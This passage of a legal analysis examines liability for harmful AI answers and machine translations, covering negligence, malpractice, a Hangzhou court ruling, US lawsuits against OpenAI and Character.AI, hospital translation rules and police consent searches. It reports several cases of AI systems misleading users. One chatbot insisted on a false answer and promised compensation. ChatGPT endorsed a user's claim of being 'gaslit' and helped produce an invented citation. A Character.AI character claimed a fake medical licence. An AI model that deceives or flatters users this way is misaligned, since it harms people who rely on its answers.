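A provider could also show users when an answer is doubtful. The model's own probabilities are an imperfect guide, since a model can assign a high probability to a false sentence. Comparing the answer with its source is more promising. In the deadline example, the summary gave 60 days and the cited page gave 30, so software that compared the two numbers could have caught the mistake. This is the taxpayer's best argument on breach, because the provider's system had already fetched the correct figure. A general notice that AI makes mistakes would have helped him less, because it also appears beside correct answers, so readers learn to ignore it.

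Testing matters most for translation, because a system with a good average score can still perform poorly in particular languages. A provider that offers almost 250 languages could test a few hundred standard dosing phrases in each and add warnings where the results are bad, even though it cannot have experts read every kind of text in every language. Failing to test would not help the provider in court, because the court would consider what the provider should have known as well as what it did know.

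Once someone reports an error, the provider can no longer call it unforeseeable. Developers cannot simply delete a false sentence from a language model, but they can block a summary for a particular query or add a filter. If the roofing firm in the false-accusation example sends Google a screenshot and the accusation is still there a month later, the firm has a much stronger case for that month than for the period before the report. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* describes a similar rule that China's Supreme People's Court has adopted. A provider may be liable if it receives proper notice that its service is generating content that infringes someone's personality rights, which include reputation, and does not act promptly.

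American evidence law also removes one reason for leaving errors uncorrected. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use an improvement made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent. The provider can therefore correct the dosing translation after the patient's accident without giving her evidence of breach.

### How malpractice claims work

Malpractice is negligence in professional work. The claimant usually has to show a professional relationship, conduct below the standard of a competent practitioner, and resulting harm. Judges and jurors generally need other practitioners to explain what a competent colleague would have done. American courts make an exception for mistakes that any layperson can recognise, such as leaving an instrument inside a patient.

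The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one, and the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that the opinion must have a logical basis. A profession therefore largely sets its own standard, subject to a check by the courts. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors must also take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks, even if many other doctors would not. German law has a similar starting point, because section 630a of the Civil Code requires medical treatment to meet generally accepted professional standards unless the parties agree otherwise.

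Lawyers must likewise show the skill of competent colleagues, and missing a deadline is a typical failure. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a woman asked a Minnesota lawyer whether she could sue over medical treatment that had left her husband paralysed. He told her he did not think she had a case and did not mention the two-year time limit for suing. She signed no agreement and paid no fee. By the time she consulted someone else, the time limit had passed. The Minnesota Supreme Court found that a lawyer-client relationship existed and upheld an award of $649,500. The couple also had to prove they would have won the medical case, as clients who sue over a lost claim normally must.

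If a human tax lawyer had told the taxpayer that he had 60 days to challenge the assessment, the taxpayer would have a good malpractice claim, provided that the challenge would have succeeded.

### What human translators owe

Translators are the closest human comparison for the dosage example, but little case law covers them. Byrne's *Caveat Translator* (2007) reports that Ansaldi's 1999 review of ten years of American rulings found no translator held liable for a poor translation. Byrne's own searches found no such case either. Neither search was exhaustive, and some disputes may have been settled privately. Without a known ruling to follow, the standard of care has to come from general principles.

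On those principles, translators must work with the skill ordinary in their profession. Someone who advertises expertise in engineering texts must meet the standard of a specialist, while a generalist may be excused for mistranslating an obscure technical term. Byrne also expects courts to judge translators mainly by how they worked, so a translator who followed a careful procedure may escape liability even if an error remains. Ansaldi thought this leniency would not extend to routine work that needs no special skill, where a translator could be liable even after following every appropriate procedure.

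Byrne gives an example from 1996, when the German manual for a bread-making machine mistranslated the English word "steam" as "smoke", so users expected smoke. When a fault made the machine overheat and give off poisonous smoke, users who trusted the manual let it fill the room. The manufacturer paid compensation and recalled the product. Byrne found no sign that anyone sued the translator, but he thought a court would have been severe, because both words are in any bilingual dictionary. The error in the patient's translation, "twice a day" for "every second day", is equally basic, and a human professional who made it could hardly call the phrase difficult.

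A professional translator would also ask what the translation is for. Byrne argues that translators cannot avoid responsibility by failing to ask, if asking is normal practice. He borrows a distinction from writing on librarians, who bear more responsibility for information they produce than for information they pass on. He counts translators as producers because even a literal translation requires choices about meaning. That argument applies to software that writes a new sentence in another language, however the software works.

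### Whether an AI tool should meet a professional's standard

The argument for holding providers to a professional's standard of care is that their tools do the same work and invite the same trust. People used to need a translator for a foreign medicine label and often a lawyer for a tax appeal, and now many ask a free tool. The companies encourage this by presenting the output in confident, finished prose. If they gain users by replacing professionals, it seems unfair to give those users less protection than a professional's clients have.

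In English law, however, the standard of care can depend on whom the customer chose as well as on the type of work. In *Phillips v William Whiteley* (1938), a jeweller pierced a woman's ears and she developed an infection. The judge required the care of a reasonable jeweller, not that of a surgeon, because she had gone to a jeweller. A provider can use this case to argue that people who choose a free app should not expect the standard of a certified medical translator. The argument is strongest where the tool looks like a general convenience. It fails if the company advertises "professional-quality medical translation", because the company is then claiming a professional's skill.

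Providers have four further objections, the weakest of which is that the user pays no fee. The client in *Togstad* paid nothing, and *Hedley Byrne* established that free advice can be negligent.

The lack of a licence is also a weak objection to comparing the provider with professionals. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a New York chiropractor without a medical licence had treated a woman who became paralysed. The state's highest court held that anyone who offers medical treatment must meet the standards of those who may lawfully give it. If missing qualifications lowered the standard, untrained people would have an advantage over trained ones. The objection also does not apply to most translation, which people in many countries may do for money without a licence.

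A provider can more plausibly say that it has no professional relationship with its users. A lawyer hears the client's story, asks about missing facts and can decline the case, while a search engine receives only one line of text. But *Togstad* involved a single meeting, and a chatbot that asks follow-up questions over several weeks may gather more information about a user than that lawyer did. The objection is therefore stronger for AI summaries and simple translation apps than for conversational assistants.

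The strongest of the four arguments is that the provider does not know the user's purpose. The same translation may satisfy a tourist's curiosity or determine a patient's dose, and these uses call for different levels of care. But this is a reason to adjust the standard to the input, which can reveal the purpose. Software that can read a photographed label can also recognise that it is a medicine label, and the taxpayer stated his purpose in the query.

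A harder problem is deciding whose practice counts. If judges applied *Bolam* and treated other AI companies as the relevant profession, the industry could make a weak precaution sufficient by adopting it widely. If they chose human translators, they would be comparing people with a tool that may be more accurate on average and still make mistakes no competent person would make. A surgeon's excellent record is no defence to one careless operation, but the provider's employees did not write the faulty sentence. They made decisions about design, testing and warnings that affected millions of sentences. A court can sensibly call those decisions, rather than the sentence itself, careful or careless.

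For a general tool, the better standard is therefore that of a reasonable provider of such tools. Professional practice remains useful evidence. If any competent translator would double-check a dose, an expert can testify to that, and an engineer can explain whether software could do the same at an acceptable cost. A provider that markets its tool as a replacement for a professional should have to meet the professional's standard for that work.

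### The Hangzhou ruling

A Chinese court has applied a negligence test to a chatbot's false answer. The fullest account is Song and Wu's (2026) People's Court Daily report, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, whose title calls the case China's first tort suit over a generative AI "hallucination". On 29 June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The answer contained false information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot replied that the campus did exist and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After he entered information from the university's official website, it generated a reply admitting the error and suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

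The court dismissed the claim. It held that the promise of 100,000 yuan was not binding, because an AI system has no legal personality and the company had neither used the chatbot to communicate such a promise nor agreed to be bound by its output. The court then applied fault liability under article 1165 of the Civil Code rather than strict product liability, because Chinese regulations classify generative AI as a service. According to Song and Wu, the judges also reasoned that such a service has no specific use against which to inspect its quality, that the information it produces is not normally highly dangerous, and that providers cannot sufficiently foresee and control each answer. The judges also feared that strict liability would hold back the industry.

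The court described three levels of care in deciding whether the company was at fault. Providers must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. They must prominently explain that answers may be inaccurate, and warn users immediately when their important interests are at stake. They must also use the industry's usual technical measures to make answers more reliable. The court found that the company had taken enough care, because it had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and used retrieval-augmented generation.

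CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, confirms the outcome based on the court's announcement. It adds that the company had completed the state-required security filings and assessments for the model and gave evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court would demand more of services that extend into fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship. The full judgment was not public when the analysis appeared in February 2026. Neither side appealed, so the ruling is final.

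Liang had a weak case under any standard of care. He claimed to have missed a chance to apply and spent money checking the information, but he offered no evidence of a loss, and the court found that the false answer had not affected his decision. The judges therefore did not have to decide how much care a provider owes to someone seriously injured by an answer. CTILS treats this as an open question. The patient could argue that a medicine label calls for the immediate warning the court described. The taxpayer could argue the same, because the court's duty to warn covers professional questions that affect a person's property.

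The reliance on usual industry measures is the most doubtful part of the reasoning. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugboats lost their barges' cargo in a storm that they could have avoided with working radios. Few tugs had radios, but Judge Hand found the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. The same concern applies to retrieval-augmented generation, which Google uses for AI Overviews. Many overviews in the health study described earlier still contained statements that doctors had warned against. An American or English judge could accept that a company used the common technique and still ask why it omitted an inexpensive further check.

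Chinese courts are likely to keep the fault rule. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that Lv (2026), in *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, describes as its first document on deciding AI disputes. Zhao explains that under this guidance, ordinary fault liability applies to torts involving AI unless an existing law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it poses, what the parties did to prevent harm and how well they could foresee and control the risk. The guidance is judicial policy rather than legislation, but it applies to courts throughout the country. Its factors allow a stricter result than Liang's where the danger is greater.

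### Chatbots that practise without a licence

In the United States, some litigants and legislators object that the company had no right to provide that kind of service at all, whether or not the chatbot's answer was careless.

The best-known suit is *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI*, in the federal court in Chicago. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the insurer's allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, and her lawyer later told her that she could not reopen it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to prepare more than 60 court filings, which included an invented citation. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of process and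 practising law without a licence. It seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It also argues that a program which predicts words cannot have the knowledge and intent that the other two claims require. Nippon replies that OpenAI is the defendant and is responsible for its tool. Kalish sees a weakness in Nippon's reliance on an older Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals, instead of the 1917 statute that prohibits corporations from providing legal services. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. Even a victory for Nippon would do little to establish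 whether providers are liable to misled users, because Nippon was the user's opponent and complains about the cost of fighting her.

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued in state court to stop Character Technologies, the company behind the role-playing service Character.AI, from practising medicine unlawfully. One of the service's characters had said it held a Pennsylvania licence and supplied an invalid number, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character AI Over Fake Medical Claim*. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) found that chatbots on five other sites also gave reporters false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The statute quoted in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) lets the state obtain an injunction without showing that anyone was injured. That makes the state's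 case easier, but an injunction would only order the company to stop, and injured users would have to bring their own claims.

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that dangerous and inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. His position is much closer to the patient's than Nippon's is, because he used the tool himself and suffered bodily harm.

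State legislators have concentrated on mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. An October count in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) has six states with laws aimed at such tools, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. The lists may differ because Moen counted all laws on the subject, not only bans, but only those he could read in an official source. A California bill would require a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice in mental health treatment (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, wants to let AI support clinicians without practising psychotherapy itself (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*). It was still a bill in mid-September,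 and California is not on Ruder's November list.

Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing conversations with users. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies misrepresentation of licensed professional services as one of the laws' common targets. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. More may follow, since state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

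A statute of this kind can help an injured person even if it does not mention compensation. In many American states, breaking a safety law establishes negligence, or is evidence of it, when the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm. This rule is harder to apply to licensing laws, because someone without a licence may still have been careful. In *Brown v. Shyne* the court refused to treat the defendant's lack of a licence as evidence of negligence, although New York's legislature later changed that rule for unauthorised medical practice.

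None of the three invented claimants gains much from these laws. Translating a label is not diagnosis or treatment. The taxpayer asked for a general time limit, and American courts usually distinguish publishing legal information from advising a person on his own case. Germany's Federal Court of Justice similarly allowed a publisher in 2021 to offer software that assembled contracts from customers' answers to standard questions, because the software did not examine anyone's individual case. A chatbot that reads a user's tax assessment and tells him whether to contest it would be much harder to defend on that ground.

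## Who answers when a hospital or police officer relies on a free translation

The patient in the dosage example used the translation app herself. Suppose instead that a hospital nurse pastes the discharge instructions into the same free app, prints the result and hands it to her, and she takes the same overdose. She has two possible defendants, the hospital and the app's provider. The hospital can argue that the error came from the software, and the provider can argue that no hospital should rely on an unchecked free translation for a prescription.

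### Why the hospital is the easier defendant

A hospital that blames a free translation for harm to a patient has a weak excuse. It already owes its patients a duty of care, it is generally liable for its employees' carelessness, and telling patients how to take their medicine is part of treating them. A nurse who cannot read the translation also knows that she cannot check whether it is accurate.

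The standard example of the harm mistranslation can cause in a hospital is a human error. In 1980, 18-year-old Willie Ramirez arrived at a Florida hospital in a coma. His Spanish-speaking family thought something he had eaten had made him ill, and they used the word "intoxicado", which can mean that. The emergency staff understood "intoxicated" and treated him for a drug overdose. He actually had bleeding in the brain, which doctors found only about two days later, and he became quadriplegic. Nobody had called a professional interpreter, apparently because both sides believed they understood each other.

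The $71 million that most accounts give for the malpractice settlement appears to be the total of payments spread over Ramirez's expected lifetime, so the settlement was worth much less when the parties agreed to it. Some accounts describe it as a single payment.

English courts have also held hospitals responsible for what their staff tell patients. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the hospital had a duty not to give him misleading information that could foreseeably injure him, and that his decision to leave did not break the causal link. In *Rajatheepan v Barking, Havering and Redbridge NHS Trust* (2018), the High Court found a hospital liable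 because staff had not made sure that a Tamil-speaking mother understood how to feed her newborn son, who suffered brain damage. A hospital that harmed a patient by giving them a translation with the wrong dose would probably be liable too.

In Germany, section 630c of the Civil Code requires whoever provides treatment to explain it understandably, including what the patient must do afterwards. A translated printout that gives the wrong dose does not meet this requirement.

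### How often machines mistranslate medical instructions

A court deciding whether the hospital was careless would ask what the hospital should have known about the tool, and the answer depends heavily on the language being translated.

The older research tested an earlier version of Google Translate. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, asked native speakers of seven languages to judge translations of 20 common phrases. Accuracy ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. A 2019 study found that Google Translate correctly translated 92% of Spanish sentences and 81% of Chinese ones.

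Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, ran a more realistic test with 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued. Professional translators and a Microsoft system each translated them into four languages. Other professional translators then scored 148 short sections without knowing who or what had translated them. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care, and referred unclear cases to paediatricians.

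| Language | Machine: sections with a clinically significant error | Professional: sections with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One translation turned a warning to expect "changes in sensation" after surgery into "changes in poetry", an error a parent would probably notice. A more dangerous translation left out the instruction to take rescue medication when symptoms worsened. A parent who could not read the English would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

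The Microsoft system was a neural machine translation model, trained specifically to translate, rather than a general-purpose language model. The hospital had also tried a language model, but its translation staff preferred the specialised system's output and its informatics leaders worried that a language model would invent text. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a language model would have done. They do show that professional translators make harmful mistakes, so a patient cannot prove carelessness just by showing that a human would have been safer on average.

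Language models have done better in small comparisons. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four sets of instructions, each translated into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional medical translators found potentially harmful content in three of Google Translate's 12 translations, three of Copilot's 12 and none of ChatGPT-4's 12. ChatGPT-4's result is encouraging, but 12 translations are too few to show that harmful errors are rare. Another study, summarised in *Beyond translation*, found GPT-4 about 89% accurate and Google Translate about 80% accurate in Russian, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of the instruction sets.

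*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of newer models. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 medical documents into eight languages. A model then translated each result back into English, and software scored how closely the meaning matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. The four models averaged between 0.92 and 0.99. Haitian Creole and Tagalog, which have little text online, scored about as well as Spanish.

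That is a large improvement on the results for less common languages a few years earlier, but the scores do not measure harm. A long leaflet with one wrong dose would still be very close in meaning to the original. The documents were also standard texts about cancer and vaccines, which are tidier than a doctor's hurried notes. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a 2026 pilot with real instructions, reviewers found Claude Sonnet's Spanish clinically acceptable and flagged one case, over regional vocabulary. Nobody seems to have published a rate of harmful errors, based on human review, for the newest models across many languages.

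Speech remains harder to translate. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (2026), Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues tested the free app in early 2026 with 14 passages from recorded medical appointments, including hesitations such as "um" and "ah". Across six languages, 33.3% of the app's translations contained a clinically significant error, compared with 4.8% of the interpreters'. The app's rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese combined, and 42.9% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili combined.

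The comparison was not perfectly even, because the interpreters heard the original recordings while the app translated a researcher's reading of them. Passages averaged 78.5 words, and each counted as wrong if it contained one serious mistake, so the error rate per sentence would be lower. Even so, a clinic that uses the app to explain treatment in Burmese would struggle to argue that a serious error was unforeseeable.

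### The American rule that a human must check

For most American hospitals, a federal regulation already partly settles what counts as reasonable care. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination, including by national origin, in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this ban to language in its rule *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

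Under the rule, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions with a dose would almost always need this review. For conversations that require interpretation, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter, so a voice app alone is not enough.

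HHS proposed the requirement in 2022 because it had reviewed the research and concluded that every study showed machine translation error rates too high for use in health settings, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Newer models weaken that reasoning for Spanish, but hospitals must follow the rule for every language until HHS changes it.

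The human-review requirement was still in force in late July 2026, after two legal changes. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that contains it, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force. On 24 July 2026, HHS also repealed rules against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. That repeal concerned a different statute, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, and did not affect other laws, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

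A patient who wants compensation would probably cite the rule in an ordinary malpractice claim. Suing under section 1557 itself is harder. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the US Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress in such suits, and a hospital that was careless about translation may not have discriminated intentionally. In a malpractice case, the patient can argue that a careful hospital would have followed a federal safety requirement. The hospital could still answer that a reviewer would have missed the error too.

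The rule does not bind the provider merely because a hospital uses its app. It also does not help the patient in the original dosage example, who translated her medicine label at home.

### When the hospital's mistake relieves the provider

Two careless parties can both be legal causes of one injury. The later party's carelessness relieves the earlier party of liability only if a court treats it as an intervening cause that breaks the link between the first mistake and the harm.

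American courts often ask whether the injury resulted from one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If a translation provider was careless because it knew that clinics gave patients unchecked translations, it cannot easily escape liability by blaming a clinic that did so. Feinberg and colleagues chose Google Translate for their study because health workers in free and volunteer clinics rely on it so much. Evidence of such heavy reliance makes the clinic's conduct foreseeable.

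English and German courts are also reluctant to excuse the first wrongdoer. In *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011), a family doctor referred a child with an infected hip to hospital too late, and the hospital then treated her badly. The Court of Appeal held the family doctor liable for the permanent damage because the hospital's mistakes were not serious enough to break the causal link. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a second doctor's error relieves the first only if it is an extreme departure from medical standards. By comparison, a busy nurse who trusts a popular translation app has made an ordinary mistake.

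Who is liable can depend on what the hospital knew. In *Taylor v Rover* (1966), a splinter from a chisel injured a worker after the employer had learned that the chisel was dangerously brittle but kept it in use. An English judge held that the employer's conduct relieved the manufacturer of liability. A hospital would be in a similar position if staff had reported that the app confused "every second day" with "twice a day" and managers had let them keep using it. A notice that the app can make mistakes gives the hospital much less information, because it does not identify the dangerous phrase.

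The provider's best argument concerns reliance more than causation. Section 311 of the Restatement (Second) covers false information that leads to physical injury, and it also protects third persons whom the speaker should expect the information to endanger. The patient who received the printout could be such a person. But the person who received the information from the provider, here the nurse, must have acted on it reasonably. If federal law required a human check and the hospital skipped it, the provider can argue that the reliance was unreasonable and the claim therefore fails. The patient's own reasonable trust in the printout would not help her, because she did not get the information from the provider.

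The patient could reply that section 311 is only one route to liability, and that the provider created a physical danger by releasing software it knew produced wrong doses. An English court might find that more persuasive, because the injured passenger in *Perrett v Collins* had a claim against the aircraft's inspector even though someone else flew the plane. But the inspector's certificate was meant to make flying safe, and a translation app has no such specific purpose unless its provider advertises it to hospitals.

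If the hospital and the translation provider are both liable, English and German law let the patient recover her full loss from either, and the one that pays can then claim a share from the other. American states differ, and many make each defendant pay only its own share in at least some cases. Suppose a court values the injury at 400,000 euros and finds the hospital three-quarters responsible. In Germany, the patient could collect the whole sum from the hospital, which could then seek 100,000 euros from the provider. In an American state that limits each defendant to its own share, she would have to prove the provider's liability herself to recover the last quarter.

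The hospital can recover its 100,000 euros only if the provider was legally responsible to the patient. Otherwise it has to rely on its own relationship with the provider. As the user of a free app, it has probably negotiated no promise of accuracy and no right to reimbursement, so it may have to bear the full cost of an injury. A hospital that pays for a medical translation service can demand both protections.

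### Police searches agreed to through Google Translate

American courts have examined free translation tools most closely in criminal cases. Police may search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, and some officers have used Google Translate to ask for that consent.

The leading decision is *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), from the US District Court for the District of Kansas. On 21 September 2017, state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen. Wolting testified that he asked either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and that Cruz-Zamora agreed. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

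Google Translate renders "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?". "Search" can mean to examine something or to look for it, and "buscar" has the second meaning. When an interpreter used the program to translate the Spanish back into English, it produced "Can I find the car". A Spanish speaker would more naturally use "registrar" for a police search. Cruz-Zamora could perhaps have guessed what Wolting meant, but according to the same interpreter, he said nine times during the stop that he did not understand.

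The government had to prove that Cruz-Zamora's consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and Judge Carlos Murguia found that it had not. The patrol car's camera had recorded Cruz-Zamora saying "Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." But nobody had kept a record of what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen, so the judge could not tell what Cruz-Zamora was agreeing to.

Courts sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake, and the government then argued that the mistake was Google's. Murguia rejected the argument because it was unreasonable to rely on Google Translate for consent to a search, especially when better options existed. Wolting had accepted that a live interpreter would be more reliable. The judge excluded the drugs from evidence.

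A federal court in southern Texas had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *United States v. Salas Antuna*. The officer also used "Puedo buscar", but he had first asked in English and pointed to his eyes and the boot of the car. The driver opened the boot. The court accepted that the officer had reasonably relied on the translation. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019) described two such decisions as mixed. The driver's response explains much of the difference, since opening the boot showed that he understood the request.

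Neither ruling decided whether Google was liable, because Google was not a party and nobody asked for compensation. In *Cruz-Zamora* the government had to prove consent, so the missing record helped the driver. In a damages claim against Google, the driver would have to prove what the screen showed, and without that record he would probably lose. He would also have to show that Google had been careless, a question Murguia had no reason to decide.

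A provider could even cite the decision in its defence, because the court held an officer's reliance on the translation unreasonable. But the decision is weaker support now, because Murguia relied on testimony that Google Translate translated literally and could not consider context, which is not true of a modern language model. A single typed sentence still gives any model little context, but an officer today could ask the model to explain that the driver may refuse.

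A driver harmed by an unlawful search can sue the officer under section 1983, a federal statute that lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their constitutional rights. Officers have qualified immunity unless the violation was clear under existing law, and one trial court's ruling will rarely make it clear. Someone whose car an officer damages after a mistranslated question may therefore be unable to win a claim against anyone.

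Police can also act on a translation that nobody requested. In October 2017, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a photograph on Facebook. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Police released him after several hours, and Facebook apologised. The police's failure to ask an Arabic speaker was at least as serious as the software's error.

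### The missing judgments against translation providers

No court appears to have ordered a provider of free translation to pay compensation for a mistranslation, and earlier searches found no such ruling against a human translator either. An unreported decision may exist, and private settlements leave no judgment, but a successful claim against Google or DeepL would have attracted wide attention.

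The main reason for not suing the translation provider is probably that an easier defendant is available. A patient injured in hospital can sue the hospital, which is insured and undoubtedly owed her a duty. Adding the provider would bring disputes about duty, causation and the terms of use, often without increasing what she can recover. The hospital has more reason to pursue the provider, but doing so would draw attention to its own decision to use a free app without checking the translation.

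Many victims never discover the mistake. Someone who cannot read the original may blame the illness or herself, and by the time a relative compares the two texts, the translation may no longer be available. A record of the translation can be missing even when a police camera filmed the whole conversation, as in *Cruz-Zamora*. Small losses are also rarely worth suing over.

The first successful claim is therefore most likely to come from someone with a serious injury, a saved copy of the translation and no institution to sue. The patient who photographed her own medicine label fits if the app kept her history. A patient at a small volunteer clinic that carries little insurance might also fit, because the federal Volunteer Protection Act shields unpaid staff, though not the clinic itself, from many negligence claims.

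## Whether an AI answer counts as a product in the United States and Britain

Under product liability rules, the patient in the dosage example might not have to prove that the provider was careless. According to Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, an American teaching text, these rules matter most where ordinary tort law would leave an injured person uncompensated. But they apply only to products, and it is doubtful whether a free translation app counts as a product in either country.

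### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

The Restatement (Third) distinguishes three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if the design itself is unsafe. It has a warning defect if it lacks instructions or warnings that would have made it reasonably safe.

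A patient harmed by a mistranslated dose would do better to claim a design defect than a manufacturing defect. The error resembles a manufacturing defect because the app translates most labels correctly, but the same model, working as its developers built it, generates both the good translations and the bad ones. A court could treat each translation as a separately manufactured item. Few judges are likely to do so, because the provider would then be liable for harmful errors that no known precaution prevents.

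American courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative that the maker could reasonably have adopted. States differ on which test applies. California allows both, and under its risk-utility test the maker must justify the design once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978). California reserves the expectations test for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from experience.

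The patient took 14 tablets in a week instead of three or four. She can argue that users don't expect a translator to quadruple a dose, but the provider can reply that users know machine translators make mistakes. The risk-utility test gives her a stronger argument, because the automatic dosing check in the hypothetical negligence calculation, which cost less than the harm it prevented, would also count as a safer alternative design.

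Because of that overlap, strict liability helps her less than the name suggests. In a design-defect case, the court weighs much the same factors as in a negligence case, but it judges the app rather than the company's conduct. She therefore does not have to find out who omitted the check or why, but she still needs an expert to show that it would have worked.

To win on a warning defect, she would have to prove that a better warning would have changed what she did. An instruction in her own language, beside the dosing line, to confirm the dose with a pharmacist might well have done so.

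### What American law calls a product

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability defines a product in section 19 as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, also count as products if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property. Services are not products, even when provided commercially.

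The lack of a price is a minor problem for the patient. Section 20 covers companies that give away products to promote another commercial activity, such as a free translator that attracts customers for a paid one. It is harder to establish that software is similar enough to tangible property to count as a product.

Courts have been inconsistent about whether an AI answer counts as a product. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), points to an online gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another. She adds that the usual tests for defects suit the fixed condition of an ordinary product, but AI components "behave", and the law has behavioural standards only for people and companies. In Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026),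 Mark Geistfeld of New York University criticises courts for asking whether an AI system's output works like a tangible product, because nobody has explained why tangibility should determine whether strict liability or negligence applies.

### The mushroom guide and the aeronautical charts

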